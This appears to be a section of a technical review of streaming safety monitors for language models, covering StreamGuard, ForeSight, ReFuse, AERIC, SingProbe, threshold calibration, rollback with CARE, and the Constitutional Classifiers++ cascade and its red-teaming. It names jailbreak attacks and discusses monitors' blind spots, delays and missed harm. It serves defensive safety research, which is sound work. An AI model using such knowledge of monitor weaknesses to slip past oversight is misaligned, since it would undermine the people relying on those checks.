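A forecaster can also do well by recognising dangerous topics. If half the prompts in a test lead to a harmful response 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a monitor that only distinguishes the two kinds of prompt would get an AUROC of 0.90, since it would rank a random harmful response above a random harmless one in 81% of cases and tie them in another 18%. Among responses to the same prompt, its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

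Accurate early prediction is therefore weak evidence that a monitor has found signs of harm in the response. Better evidence comes from comparing safe and harmful responses to the same prompt, as in the work on HaloGuard. This comparison still doesn't show whether a stopped response would have stayed safe. To find out, researchers have to let the model finish the response, preferably several times from the same prefix.

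### StreamGuard: scoring prefixes by their continuations

In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a guard called StreamGuard to predict expected harm directly. StreamGuard reads only text, and its main versions are fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A linear head gives every prefix a score from 0 to 1.

To make the training targets, they cut a response at many points and have four models from the Llama and Qwen families continue it, four times each. Qwen3Guard-Gen then scores each completed response, and the target is the average,

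$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}\big(X,\, y_{\le t},\, \tilde y^{(m)}\big), \qquad M = 16,$$

where $\tilde y^{(m)}$ is a sampled continuation and $\mathcal{O}$ is the judge's score. The complete response keeps its original yes-or-no label. The Qwen Team also sampled continuations for Qwen3Guard-Stream, but used them to find the point where harm begins. StreamGuard keeps the averages.

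This takes a lot of compute. For a 500-token response, sampling at each of the first 64 tokens and every second token after that takes about 4,500 continuations. Sparser targets, sampled at the first token and then at every eighth token, take only about 1,000 and gave the guard the same average F1 on responses.

The table compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode. "On time" means the first alarm came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The on-time figures come from 813 unsafe responses. All figures are percentages.

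| Guard | F1 on responses | On time | Never flagged | Harmless XSTest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 81.0 | 91.0 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 80.4 | 89.9 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard, average score | 81.9 | 92.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 79.0 | 95.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 80.9 | 82.5 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| StreamGuard, Llama 3 8B continuations only | 80.9 | 93.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
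| StreamGuard, Qwen2.5 7B continuations only | 80.4 | 85.9 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

StreamGuard is slightly better than both Qwen guards on every measure, but the experiment doesn't show that forecasting is the reason. The guards also differ in their base models and training data, and StreamGuard trained on the training splits of several of the benchmarks. A fair test of the training target would be to train two copies of the same guard on the same responses, one with averages and one with boundary labels.

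The timing test is also a poor test of forecasting. All 813 responses are unsafe, and in 91% of them the first sentence is already unsafe. A guard that raised the alarm at the first token of every response would score 100%. The low false-alarm rate on XSTest shows that this guard doesn't do that, and that alarming vocabulary alone doesn't usually trigger it, but not how it behaves when a dangerous request gets a safe answer.

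That gap matters because Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts. Every unsafe response in their training data answers an unsafe prompt, so they saw no need to sample continuations for harmless ones. This saves computation, but every harmless prompt then has a safe outcome in training, which makes the prompt an easy shortcut for predicting the outcome.

The variants in the table show how much the forecast depends on the way the targets are built. If the target is the highest of the 16 scores, it is high whenever *any* continuation turned harmful. When 10% of continuations are harmful, at least one of 16 will be harmful 81% of the time, so this version learns to treat many fairly safe prefixes as dangerous. It raises alarms earlier and flags more harmless responses.

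The rate of on-time alarms also depends on which model writes the training continuations. Training on continuations from Llama 3 8B alone gave 93.8% on-time alarms, compared with 85.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. Expected harm depends on both the prefix and the model that continues it, so forecasts may be systematically too high or too low for an operator protecting a different model. Mixing continuations from four models makes the training target less dependent on any one of them, but doesn't match it to the model that the guard will protect.

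Kavumba and colleagues also count portability as an advantage of their method. Their targets are attached to pieces of text, so they could train Gemma and Qwen guards on targets made for Llama's tokens. A Gemma guard with 1 billion parameters reached an F1 of 81.3%, higher than the Llama guard of the same size. But portability doesn't seem like a strong reason to prefer forecasting over boundary labels. Kavumba and colleagues say those labels depend on one model's tokens, but HaloGuard's developers marked the boundary by character, which works with any tokeniser.

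### ForeSight: predicting the outcome after one token

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts the final label much earlier, from the generating model's hidden states just after the first response token. It predicts the label directly, whereas Han and colleagues' SafeSwitch splits a similar prediction into the danger of the request and the model's compliance.

Most of the method is about compressing the hidden states:

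1. In each layer, a linear classifier learns to predict the final label. A penalty on the size of its weights pushes many of them to zero.
2. The system ranks the layer's dimensions by the size of their weights and keeps the top ones, until they account for 35% of the total weight.
3. It groups dimensions that rise and fall together across the training examples, and replaces each group with its average.
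4. It multiplies each layer's averages by a number that reflects how well that layer's classifier did on validation data. A small neural network then combines the layers into one probability.

On one dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and raised accuracy from 74.4% to 79.1%.

Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answer prompts from five safety datasets. Three judge models then labeled each response without seeing its prompt, and the main experiments used only the responses on which all three agreed. Hiding the prompt is sensible because it prevents a judge from calling a refusal harmful just because the request was. But dropping the disputed responses makes the task easier.

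On Llama-3.1-8B, ForeSight's accuracy was 79.1% on HarmEval, 76.7% on S-Eval and 76.5% on WildJailbreak. One text baseline, whose scores match those of a rule that never raises an alarm, had accuracies of 60.5%, 62.9% and 71.6%. So the first token's state helps predict the outcome, but the gain on WildJailbreak is five more correct predictions out of 102. On CatQA, ForeSight's accuracy was 64.6%. Flagging every response would do about as well, because nearly 63% of the responses kept from that dataset were harmful.

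The results for Qwen3-8B look better but rest on very few harmful responses. All three judges called only 9 of its 550 HarmEval responses harmful. The reported accuracy of 98.9% and F1 of 83.1% are consistent with a test set of 94 responses in which ForeSight caught the only harmful response and wrongly flagged one harmless response. Its F1 of 74.5% on CatQA is likewise consistent with catching one harmful response and making two mistakes. On tests like these, a lead of 20 or 30 points over another method is weak evidence that ForeSight is better.

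The comparison with text guards is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues say that the guards received the prompt and the first ten response tokens, but their published instructions describe the input as only the beginning of a response, without the prompt. A more informative comparison is between several probes trained on the combined data from all five datasets. ForeSight had an F1 of 72.1%, and the next best method, a simpler probe on the same early states, had 68.8%.

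It is unclear whether ForeSight detects anything that the prompt alone doesn't reveal. Nearly all its prompts come from collections of harmful or toxic requests, so it can't succeed just by telling dangerous requests from ordinary ones, but it could still learn which dangerous topics a model tends to answer. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other four, its average F1 scores for Llama were only 42% to 59%, which suggests that much of what it learns is specific to each dataset. Wang and colleagues also list safe answers to sensitive prompts as a typical kind of false alarm, which they attribute to the early states reflecting the prompt too strongly.

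The classifier was less accurate on the state before the first token than on the state after it. But it was trained only on the later state, so the drop may only mean that the two states arrange the same information differently. Training a second classifier on the earlier state would show how much the first token adds.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects what the model writes. They kept the first token fixed and shifted its hidden state away from the direction that their classifiers associate with harm. This lowered the share of harmful responses from 79.3% to 70.0%. A shift in a random direction lowered it to 74.4%, so about half of the drop did not depend on the direction they had found.

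### Diffusion models: reading the response before it has any tokens

A *masked diffusion language model* has hidden states for response positions it hasn't filled in yet, whereas an ordinary language model has none for tokens it hasn't reached. The diffusion model starts with the prompt followed by a mask token for each position in the response, and fills these in over many steps. At each step it processes the whole sequence at once, and every position can draw on the positions before and after it.

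Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, use the states at the masked positions for a detector called ReFuse, which decides before the model fills in any of them. One linear classifier reads the average final-layer state over the prompt. Another reads the average over the masked response positions. The system combines the two scores,

$$s = \lambda\, p_{\text{prompt}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{response}},$$

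and refuses if $s$ reaches a threshold. Hazimeh and colleagues choose $\lambda$ and the threshold on validation data. The prompt's states come from a separate run of the model without the masks, so ReFuse needs an extra pass and isn't a same-pass monitor.

They tested nine kinds of attack on LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model. The table shows the percentage of attempts that got a harmful answer, overall and for three of the attacks.

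| Detector | All nine | PAIR | ReNeLLM | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| Prompt states only | 11.3 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 63.4 |
| Response states only | 11.6 | 30.0 | 39.4 | 6.3 |
| ReFuse | 3.3 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 8.6 |

The two classifiers miss different attacks. The prompt-state classifier does better on PAIR, which rewrites harmful requests, and the response-state classifier does far better on DIJA, an attack designed for diffusion models. ReFuse refused under 1% of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest's harmless questions, refusals rose from 12.2% without a detector to 15.6% with one. The method helped less on another model, Dream-7B, where 87% of ReNeLLM attacks still succeeded.

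Both classifiers learned from labels on the requests, 1,024 harmful and 1,024 harmless, and neither was trained to tell a harmful answer from a safe one. The experiment therefore can't show that they forecast the response. Hazimeh and colleagues suggest that the masked positions reflect the answer taking shape, which may be true, since earlier work found that diffusion models often settle on an answer well before they finish writing it.

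The states at the masked positions also can't contain information about which of several possible answers random sampling will produce, because the model's only input before the first token appears is the prompt and a row of identical masks. So no classifier that reads these states can beat $q_0$. ReFuse is best understood as a prompt-time gate with a second, useful way of reading the prompt. Testing it as a forecaster would require training the response classifier only on harmful requests, some that the model answered and some that it refused.

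### AERIC: three scores for implicit harm

A response can be harmful without containing an alarming sentence, for example by politely and sympathetically encouraging someone to stop taking a medicine they need. *AERIC* targets this kind of implicit harm in conversations and personal advice. Its monitor reads the state of one layer of the generating model, compresses it to 128 numbers, and computes three linear scores, with 387 trained parameters in total.

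The *future-hazard* score $f_t$ predicts whether harm is about to begin. If the harm starts at token $o$, the training label at token $t$ is 1 when

$$0 \le o - t \le H$$

and 0 otherwise, where $H$ is how many tokens ahead the monitor looks. This is narrower than the targets above. A response that turns harmful 300 tokens later gets a 0 at the beginning, and under this formula so does text well past the point where the harm started. The labels come from FineHarm, which mostly contains explicit harm, so the method relies on the signal carrying over to subtler cases.

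The *support* score $c_t$ is high for safe and calming replies, and a higher score makes an alarm less likely. Its positive training examples include harmless answers to harmful prompts, so a responsible answer on a distressing subject can still score high.

The *residual* score $r_t$ compares the current state $h_t$ with a stored summary of the prompt, $p$. It learns from pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, covering 981 prompts. With $r(\delta) = w^\top\delta + b$, the loss for a pair is

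$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - r(h^{\text{unsafe}} - p) + r(h^{\text{safe}} - p)\big),$$

which falls to zero once the unsafe response scores at least 1 higher than the safe one.

These pairs are a good control for the prompt's topic. The difference between the two scores is

$$w^\top(h^{\text{unsafe}} - p) - w^\top(h^{\text{safe}} - p) = w^\top(h^{\text{unsafe}} - h^{\text{safe}}),$$

so the prompt summary cancels out. Any feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value in both responses and can't reduce the loss. The residual score has to learn from what differs between the answers. The other two scores have no such guarantee.

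The monitor adds up the scores and smooths the result with an exponential moving average:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t, \qquad m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}.$$

It raises an alarm when $m_t$ reaches a threshold. If $g_t$ jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, $m_t$ rises to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 over the next three tokens. The smoothing therefore filters out single spikes without much delay.

The monitor used the states of Qwen3-8B and had an AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of conversations with context-dependent harm, and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 0.683 and 0.822. The confidence intervals overlap on both sets, so the monitor's advantage is plausible but uncertain.

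However, these scores don't measure forecasting, because they use $m_t$ at the end of the response, when the monitor has seen the entire answer. With this smoothing, the last ten tokens contribute about 97% of the value of $m_t$. The future-hazard score also doesn't contribute most of the accuracy. On harmful advice, it reached only 0.687 alone. Adding the support score, which recognises good advice, gave the largest improvement, to 0.843, and the residual score added the last 0.015.

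A second experiment did measure early alarms, using harmful requests from HarmBench. On Qwen3-8B, *AERIC* raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64.4% of prompts, compared with 10.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But nobody labelled the responses, so an alarm counted as a success even if the model was refusing. Refusals were probably common. In the ForeSight data, all three judges rated Qwen3-8B's response safe for 458 of 550 HarmEval prompts. If the model responds safely to HarmBench prompts at a similar rate, most of *AERIC*'s alarms interrupted harmless answers.

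The timing is also consistent with a monitor that reacts mainly to the request or to the opening words. *AERIC* had flagged 57.5% of the prompts within eight tokens, and the next 56 tokens added only 6.9 percentage points. Its threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe calibration examples, while the other guards ran at their default settings, so the gap between 64.4% and 10.6% is weak evidence of which monitor is better.

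### SingProbe and tests that separate prompt from response

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by the AI Security Lab at the Chinese company Ant Group, has the best controls. SingProbe is a same-pass monitor that reads three layers of the generating model. At every token, it scores the intent of the request, the safety of the response and the risk of made-up facts in the response. The team released versions for 29 open models.

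For response safety, SingProbe learns from one label per response, like Cunningham and colleagues' probe, and also gives more weight to high-scoring tokens. The weights are

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t/T}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\beta p_{t'}/T}}, \qquad \beta = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\mathrm{std}(p)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted risk at token $t$, $\mathrm{std}(p)$ is the spread of these predictions, and $T$ and $\tau$ are constants. Early in training, the predictions hardly differ, so $\beta$ is close to 0 and all tokens count about equally. This is meant to keep a few randomly high scores from dominating before the probe has learned anything.

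The weighting trains SingProbe to keep its score low during a safe opening, even if the response later turns harmful. The training data also discourage the probe from judging a response by its prompt alone, because they pair unsafe prompts with both harmful answers and refusals. The probe therefore learns mainly to detect harm that has already appeared, and this training doesn't establish whether its score also forecasts harm.

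The team built SingStreamBench, a benchmark that tests for shortcuts. It has 210 manually checked examples, and a larger version has 2,428. Some examples pair a dangerous request with a safe refusal, so a monitor that reacts to the request raises a false alarm. Others take the safe opening of a response that turned harmful and continue it safely. A third group puts background information or a disclaimer before a harmful answer, so the harm starts later than usual.

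SingProbe had a token-level AUROC of 0.960 on the 210 examples with Ling-3.0-flash, the larger of the two main models. The best Qwen3Guard-Stream version had 0.890. The team also trained other probes on the same model and data. One that weighted all tokens equally had 0.918, and one that used Cunningham and colleagues' weights had 0.953. On the larger version of the benchmark, Cunningham and colleagues' weights did slightly better than SingProbe's, at 0.934 against 0.929. Giving high-scoring tokens more weight clearly helps, but SingProbe's adjustment to the weights makes almost no difference.

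This benchmark counts every token before the harm begins as safe, so it would penalise a monitor that correctly gives a safe opening a 90% chance of turning harmful. StreamGuard and SingProbe are therefore hard to compare on one scale, because a high score at the same token can be correct for one and an error for the other.

To test SingProbe as a forecaster, researchers would need to sample several continuations from each safe prefix and check whether the probe's score predicts how many turn unsafe. This would come close to measuring $q_t$ directly, and it would include the continuations that stay safe, which a test on unsafe responses leaves out. A handful of samples would give only a rough estimate of $q_t$. If the true probability of harm were 0.3, about 6% of prefixes would produce no unsafe continuation in eight samples.

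A correlation in such a test would show that the score contains information about whether a response that is still safe will become unsafe. The correlation could still come from the topic, because safe prefixes of responses to dangerous requests turn unsafe more often than those of responses to ordinary requests. Comparing different safe prefixes of responses to the same prompt would rule out that explanation.

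### Choosing another continuation

The system can use a forecast to choose between continuations instead of ending the response. If the forecast is wrong, the user then loses a particular wording rather than the whole answer.

Wang and colleagues tried a simple intervention with ForeSight on 25 HarmEval prompts that Llama-3.1-8B had answered harmfully. If the forecast of harm was high after the first token, the system resampled that token until the forecast was low, up to a fixed number of attempts, and then continued the response. It found a token with a low forecast for 21 of the prompts, and 17 of the final responses were safe.

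This result looks promising, but some of these prompts would have produced a safe answer on a second attempt anyway. The experiment has no comparison group in which the system picks a new first token at random, so we don't know how many of the 17 were due to the forecast. Wang and colleagues call the experiment a preliminary check.

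## From scores to a stopped response: false alarms, delay and cost

A monitor that scores every token of a 1,000-token answer has 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm, and under the simplest rule a single alarm stops the response. Its false-alarm rate per token must therefore be far lower than the rate users would tolerate per response.

### Errors per token and errors per response

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a harmless token with probability $p$, and errors at different tokens are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless response of $T$ tokens is

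$$F = 1 - (1-p)^T.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, the monitor wrongly stops about 1% of 1,000-token responses and 9.5% of 10,000-token responses. To wrongly stop only 0.05% of 1,000-token responses, it needs an error rate of about 1 in 2 million tokens.

In practice, errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated, because their scores depend on nearly the same text. A harmless paragraph about explosives in a mining manual might score high throughout. In the tests of *PGuard*, more than 95% of the samples that its attention version flagged had at least 20 consecutive tokens scoring above 0.5. Most of those samples were probably flagged correctly, but false alarms are likely to contain runs of high scores too.

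A monitor can have a higher error rate per token and still meet its target if its false alarms come in runs. With runs of 50 tokens, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 tokens affects only about 0.02% of 1,000-token responses, because each affected response contains 50 of the errors. The monitor could then meet the 0.05% target with an error rate of 1 in 40,000 tokens. Independent errors are close to the worst case. $F$ can't exceed $pT$ whatever the correlation, and in the first example $pT$ is 1%, while independent errors give 0.995%.

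The false-alarm rate also depends on what people use the model for. One version of PGuard flagged 0.21% of responses to Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and 4.43% of responses in WildChat, though some of the flagged WildChat responses may have been harmful. *SingProbe Technical Report* gives rates of 0.01% and 0.04% for its two main models, averaged over five datasets of mathematics, programming, science questions and general instructions. A low average can hide a high rate for people who work in chemistry or computer security, whose harmless conversations look most like harmful ones.

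### Setting the threshold on whole responses

An operator can avoid guessing at the correlation by counting false alarms per response. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this with the simplest stopping rule, which raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold. The operator runs the monitor on $n$ harmless responses and counts the number $k$ that it would have stopped at any point. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below a target $\varepsilon$, the operator picks the most sensitive threshold for which

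$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

The added 1 in the numerator accounts for the limited sample size. With a target of 0.05%, even a threshold that stops no harmless responses meets the condition only if the sample contains at least 1,999 of them. With 9,999 harmless responses, the threshold can stop at most four.

This rule guarantees the target rate only on average over possible calibration samples. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the rate below the target for all but a chosen small fraction of samples, which requires a more conservative threshold. Both guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the calibration data, so neither holds if users start asking about new subjects or the operator changes the model.

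The simple threshold generally raised correct alarms earlier than a more elaborate method that estimates how scores are distributed at each step and runs a statistical test on the accumulated evidence. The threshold caught nearly all the harmful responses in FineHarm, using scores from a small Streaming Content Monitor trained on that dataset. With Llama Guard's scores on a set of red-team conversations, it caught fewer than 80%. Calibration controls the false-alarm rate, but it can't separate harmful from harmless text if the guard gives both similar scores.

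Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) show in *Run One, Get Two* how much detection drops when the limit on false alarms is stricter. They set thresholds on 1,703 safe responses and tested the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream (0.6 billion parameters), SingProbe and their own method, ToRA, on the 813 unsafe responses from Qwen3Guard's timing test. They measured delay as the median number of tokens between the start of the harm and the alarm.

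| Monitor | Caught, 5% false alarms | Caught, 1% false alarms | Delay, 5% | Delay, 1% | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 61.0% | 7 | 17 | 85.9% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 48.5% | 7 | 12 | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 5 | 8.3 | 3.5% |

Tightening the false-alarm limit from 5% to 1% lowered every monitor's detection rate by about 24 percentage points, and the remaining alarms came later. Even 1% is 20 times the 0.05% in the earlier calculation. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the safe responses came from safety datasets and are harder to judge than ordinary traffic. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a detection rate reported without a false-alarm rate.

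Operators accept weaker probes because they need less time and memory than a separate guard, as the last column shows. The separate guard nearly doubled the time per token and took about 2 GiB of extra memory for a context of 8,000 tokens. ToRA gets most of the guard's accuracy with overhead close to a probe's. It adds small trained weights to the upper half of the generating model's layers and runs the adapted layers alongside the originals. The adapted layers are trained to read the generating model's KV cache, so they don't need their own, as SafeProbing's fine-tuned monitor does.

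ToRA's measured overhead is low partly because Zibakhsh and colleagues tested it with a single user. In that setting, the graphics processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so it can do extra calculations with the same weights in almost no extra time. A server handling many requests at once has less idle capacity, so the overhead would probably be higher. The generating model was also very small, at 0.6 billion parameters.

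### Repeated hits and smoothing

A monitor can also wait for more evidence before it stops the response. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two consecutive flagged tokens, and Kavumba and colleagues used the same rule to evaluate StreamGuard's responses.

If errors were independent, requiring two hits in a row would greatly reduce false stops. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 tokens, a single-hit rule would wrongly stop 63% of 1,000-token responses, and a two-hit rule about 0.1%. But if a false alarm at one token is followed by another at the next token 90% of the time, runs of false alarms last 10 tokens on average. At the same overall error rate, the single-hit rule would then wrongly stop about 9.5% of responses and the two-hit rule 8.6%. Requiring 20 hits in a row would bring the rate down to 1.3%.

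Longer requirements delay correct alarms as well. Twenty hits in a row take at least 19 tokens more than one hit, and much longer if some harmful tokens score below the threshold. If each token in a harmful passage independently has a chance $a$ of scoring above it, the expected wait is $1/a$ tokens for one hit and

$$\frac{1+a}{a^2}$$

for two in a row. When $a$ is 0.5, that is 2 tokens against 6. A brief harmful passage could end before the monitor has seen enough hits.

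Averaging has the same limitation. If each score has random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors in a window of $M$ tokens have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}.$$

Averaging scores over the 16-token window that Cunningham and colleagues used to train their probe cuts errors to a quarter of their size if the errors are independent, but only to 73% if they have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging therefore works well against isolated spikes, such as those caused by one odd word. It doesn't help when a monitor scores a whole paragraph wrongly. That monitor needs better training or a second check.

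### Checkpoints and exposed text

Checking less often saves compute but delays detection. If PGuard computes a score only at every tenth token, the next score comes at most nine tokens after harm starts. If harm is equally likely to start at any position, the average delay is 4.5 tokens. Less frequent checks save far more compute with a separate guard that has no cache, because it rereads the response at each check.

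Some guards check at the end of each sentence, which gives them a complete statement to judge but means they cannot stop a long sentence partway through. *SentGuard* (2026) counts a safe response as a false alarm if the guard flags it after any sentence. This is the right way to count for a live system, where one flag stops the response. A guard that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe prefixes, with independent errors, would stop about 2% of safe 20-sentence answers.

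The amount of harmful text that a user sees depends on four quantities:

$$E = \max(0,\; d + w + v\ell - b).$$

Here $d$ is the number of harmful tokens the monitor needs before its score would trigger an alarm, $w$ is the wait for the next checkpoint in tokens, $v$ is the model's speed in tokens per second, $\ell$ is the time the verdict takes in seconds, and $b$ is the number of tokens the system holds back. The formula assumes that the model keeps writing while the monitor works. With $d = 7$, $w = 9$, $v = 50$ and $\ell = 0.1$, the model writes 21 harmful tokens before the system stops it. Without a buffer, the user sees all 21. With a buffer of 10 tokens, the user sees 11, and with a buffer of 40, the user sees none.

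Holding back only the first few tokens protects against answers that are harmful from the start. For harm that appears later, the system needs a sliding buffer, which keeps the newest $b$ tokens hidden. The user waits once for the buffer to fill, which takes 0.8 seconds for 40 tokens at this speed, and then the text appears at the normal rate.

A buffer has to cover slow detections as well as typical ones. The delays that Zibakhsh and colleagues report are medians, so about half of the alarms took longer. For Qwen3Guard-Stream at the 1% limit, a 17-token buffer with instant checks would still expose some harmful text in roughly half of the cases the monitor caught, and all of the harmful text in the 39% it missed.

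Deleting text from the screen after an alarm doesn't replace a buffer, because the user may already have read or copied the text, and a program receiving the response may already have acted on it. The serving software also has to stop the response when the monitor raises an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs created effective jailbreaks during their tests, and they treat end-to-end testing as part of the defence.

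### Refusing, rolling back or rewriting

After an alarm, the simplest option is to end the response and show a refusal. If the alarm was false, the user loses a harmless answer, which is particularly frustrating when it was nearly finished. Fang and colleagues found that several token-trained guards tend to raise an alarm before any harm appears, so stopping can cut off an answer that would have stayed safe.

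Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, use the buffer to correct the answer instead. Their system works as follows:

1. The model writes into a hidden buffer of 40 tokens, and older tokens go to the user.
2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model reads the prompt and the whole response so far, including the buffer.
3. If the guard's verdict is "unsafe", the system deletes the buffer and removes those 40 tokens from the KV cache, which returns the model to its earlier state.
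4. The system fills the buffer again using some method that makes harm less likely, and the guard checks the new text.
5. This repeats until the guard accepts the text or the system has intervened five times.

The method for refilling the buffer mattered a great deal. The obvious choice is to let the model sample again at random. Another is *contrastive decoding*, which lowers the scores of tokens that an uncensored model would be likely to produce. Hu and colleagues' method, *introspection*, has the model criticise what it has just written, starting with an apology. The criticism becomes part of the response and steers what follows.

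They tested these on Qwen2.5-7B with prompts from BeaverTails. A separate classifier counted harmful responses, and GPT-4o judged how often a response beat a reference answer. "Wait" is the average number of tokens the user waits for, including the initial 40.

| Method | Harmful responses | Wins against reference | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback and plain retry | 10.06% | 58.3% | 66 |
| Rollback and contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.6% | 58 |
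| Rollback and introspection | 4.53% | 56.0% | 57 |

Without any intervention, 12.28% of responses were harmful, so plain retries removed less than a fifth of them. A retry keeps the prompt and the text before the buffer, which often lead the model to produce harmful text again.

Retries also give a guard more chances to miss harmful text. Suppose that each attempt at a passage is harmful 90% of the time, and that the guard independently misses 5% of harmful attempts and never flags a safe one. A system that refuses at the first alarm shows harmful text in 4.5% of cases. A system that allows five retries shows harmful text in 19% of cases and a safe passage in 42%, and the guard flags every attempt in the remaining 39%. Rolling back is therefore safest when the new attempt is much less likely to be harmful, which is the aim of introspection.

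Intervening only on flagged passages preserves response quality. When Hu and colleagues applied contrastive decoding at full strength to every token of every response, almost no response beat the reference answer, and 6.55% were still harmful. When they used rollback to apply the same method only to passages that the guard had flagged, more responses beat the reference answer and fewer were harmful.

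A rollback can't remove text that has already left the buffer, which may be why larger buffers worked better than more retries. Additional retries stopped lowering the share of harmful responses at about 4.5%, while larger buffers reduced it to about 1% with an average wait of 120 tokens (2.4 seconds at 50 tokens per second). Response quality also declined gradually.

A variant that uses less compute rolls back once, then applies the intervention to the rest of the response without further checks. The average wait fell to 40 tokens. With contrastive decoding at full strength, 3.54% of responses were harmful, a lower share than in the full system, but responses beat the reference only 45.4% of the time. At weaker settings, the variant was slightly less safe than the full system.

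These figures come from one small model and one dataset, and BeaverTails prompts are mostly not jailbreaks. A jailbreak might also make the model's self-criticism less reliable. But with a false alarm, a harmless user now gets a strange apology or a reworded passage instead of losing the whole answer, so an operator could set a more sensitive threshold than with outright refusal.

### The full cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

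A cascade is another way to make false alarms less disruptive. An alarm from the first monitor only triggers a second check, so the first monitor can be much more sensitive than one that stops responses itself.

If the first monitor costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two text classifiers. The second was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was about a third of its size and cost. The first escalated roughly 10% of traffic to the second, so the average cost was $\tfrac13 + 0.1 = 0.43$ times that of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of this cost, so escalating less would have saved little.

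Their production system therefore replaces the first classifier with the linear probe on the generating model's activations, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe monitors every exchange throughout generation. When its score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

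The second classifier doesn't have the last word, unlike the larger model in the Gemini cascade. If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined value is −0.7, and a system with a threshold of 0 would let the response continue. If the classifier gives only −1, the result is 0.65 and the system would stop the response, even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. This makes use of the finding that the probe and the text classifier make partly different mistakes. (The threshold of 0 is only for illustration.)

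The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. With $c_1$ close to 0, the cost is about 0.055, about one eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. This agrees with the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

| | Exchange classifier | Cascade of two text classifiers | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, relative to separate input and output classifiers | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Traffic sent to the second stage | No second stage | About 10% | About 5.5% |
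| Refusals on production traffic | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Red-team queries | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The production system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction comes from the cascade. The updated second-stage classifier alone used a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier, with much of the saving due to a more efficient serving pipeline. Adding a first-stage text classifier brought the total reduction to 5.4 times, and replacing that text classifier with the probe brought the reduction to about 40 times.

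Cunningham and colleagues measured the production system's refusal rate in a *shadow deployment*, in which the system scored real traffic but did not act on the results. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage escalates 5.5% of exchanges, so fewer than 1 in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. If exchanges had 1,000 tokens and errors were independent, the first stage could have an error rate of about 1 in 18,000 tokens. A monitor used alone would need a rate of about 1 in 2 million to meet the 0.05% target.

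The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. The improvement is smaller against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less traffic than the final one, so the probe mainly helped by reducing computation.

A flag rate includes correct flags as well as false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of the flagged queries were harmful. If 1 in 10,000 queries were harmful and the system caught them all, four out of five flags would still be false alarms. They also don't report how long the second check takes or how much text users would see before it finishes.

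Like the Gemini cascade, PGuard's can't catch a harmful response that its probe scores as safe. Its second check, an external guard, can still remove false alarms. On Alpaca, the probe flagged 0.215% of responses, and the guard's review reduced the blocked share to 0.056%, or 16 responses.

### What 1,700 hours of red-teaming found

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No jailbreak got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

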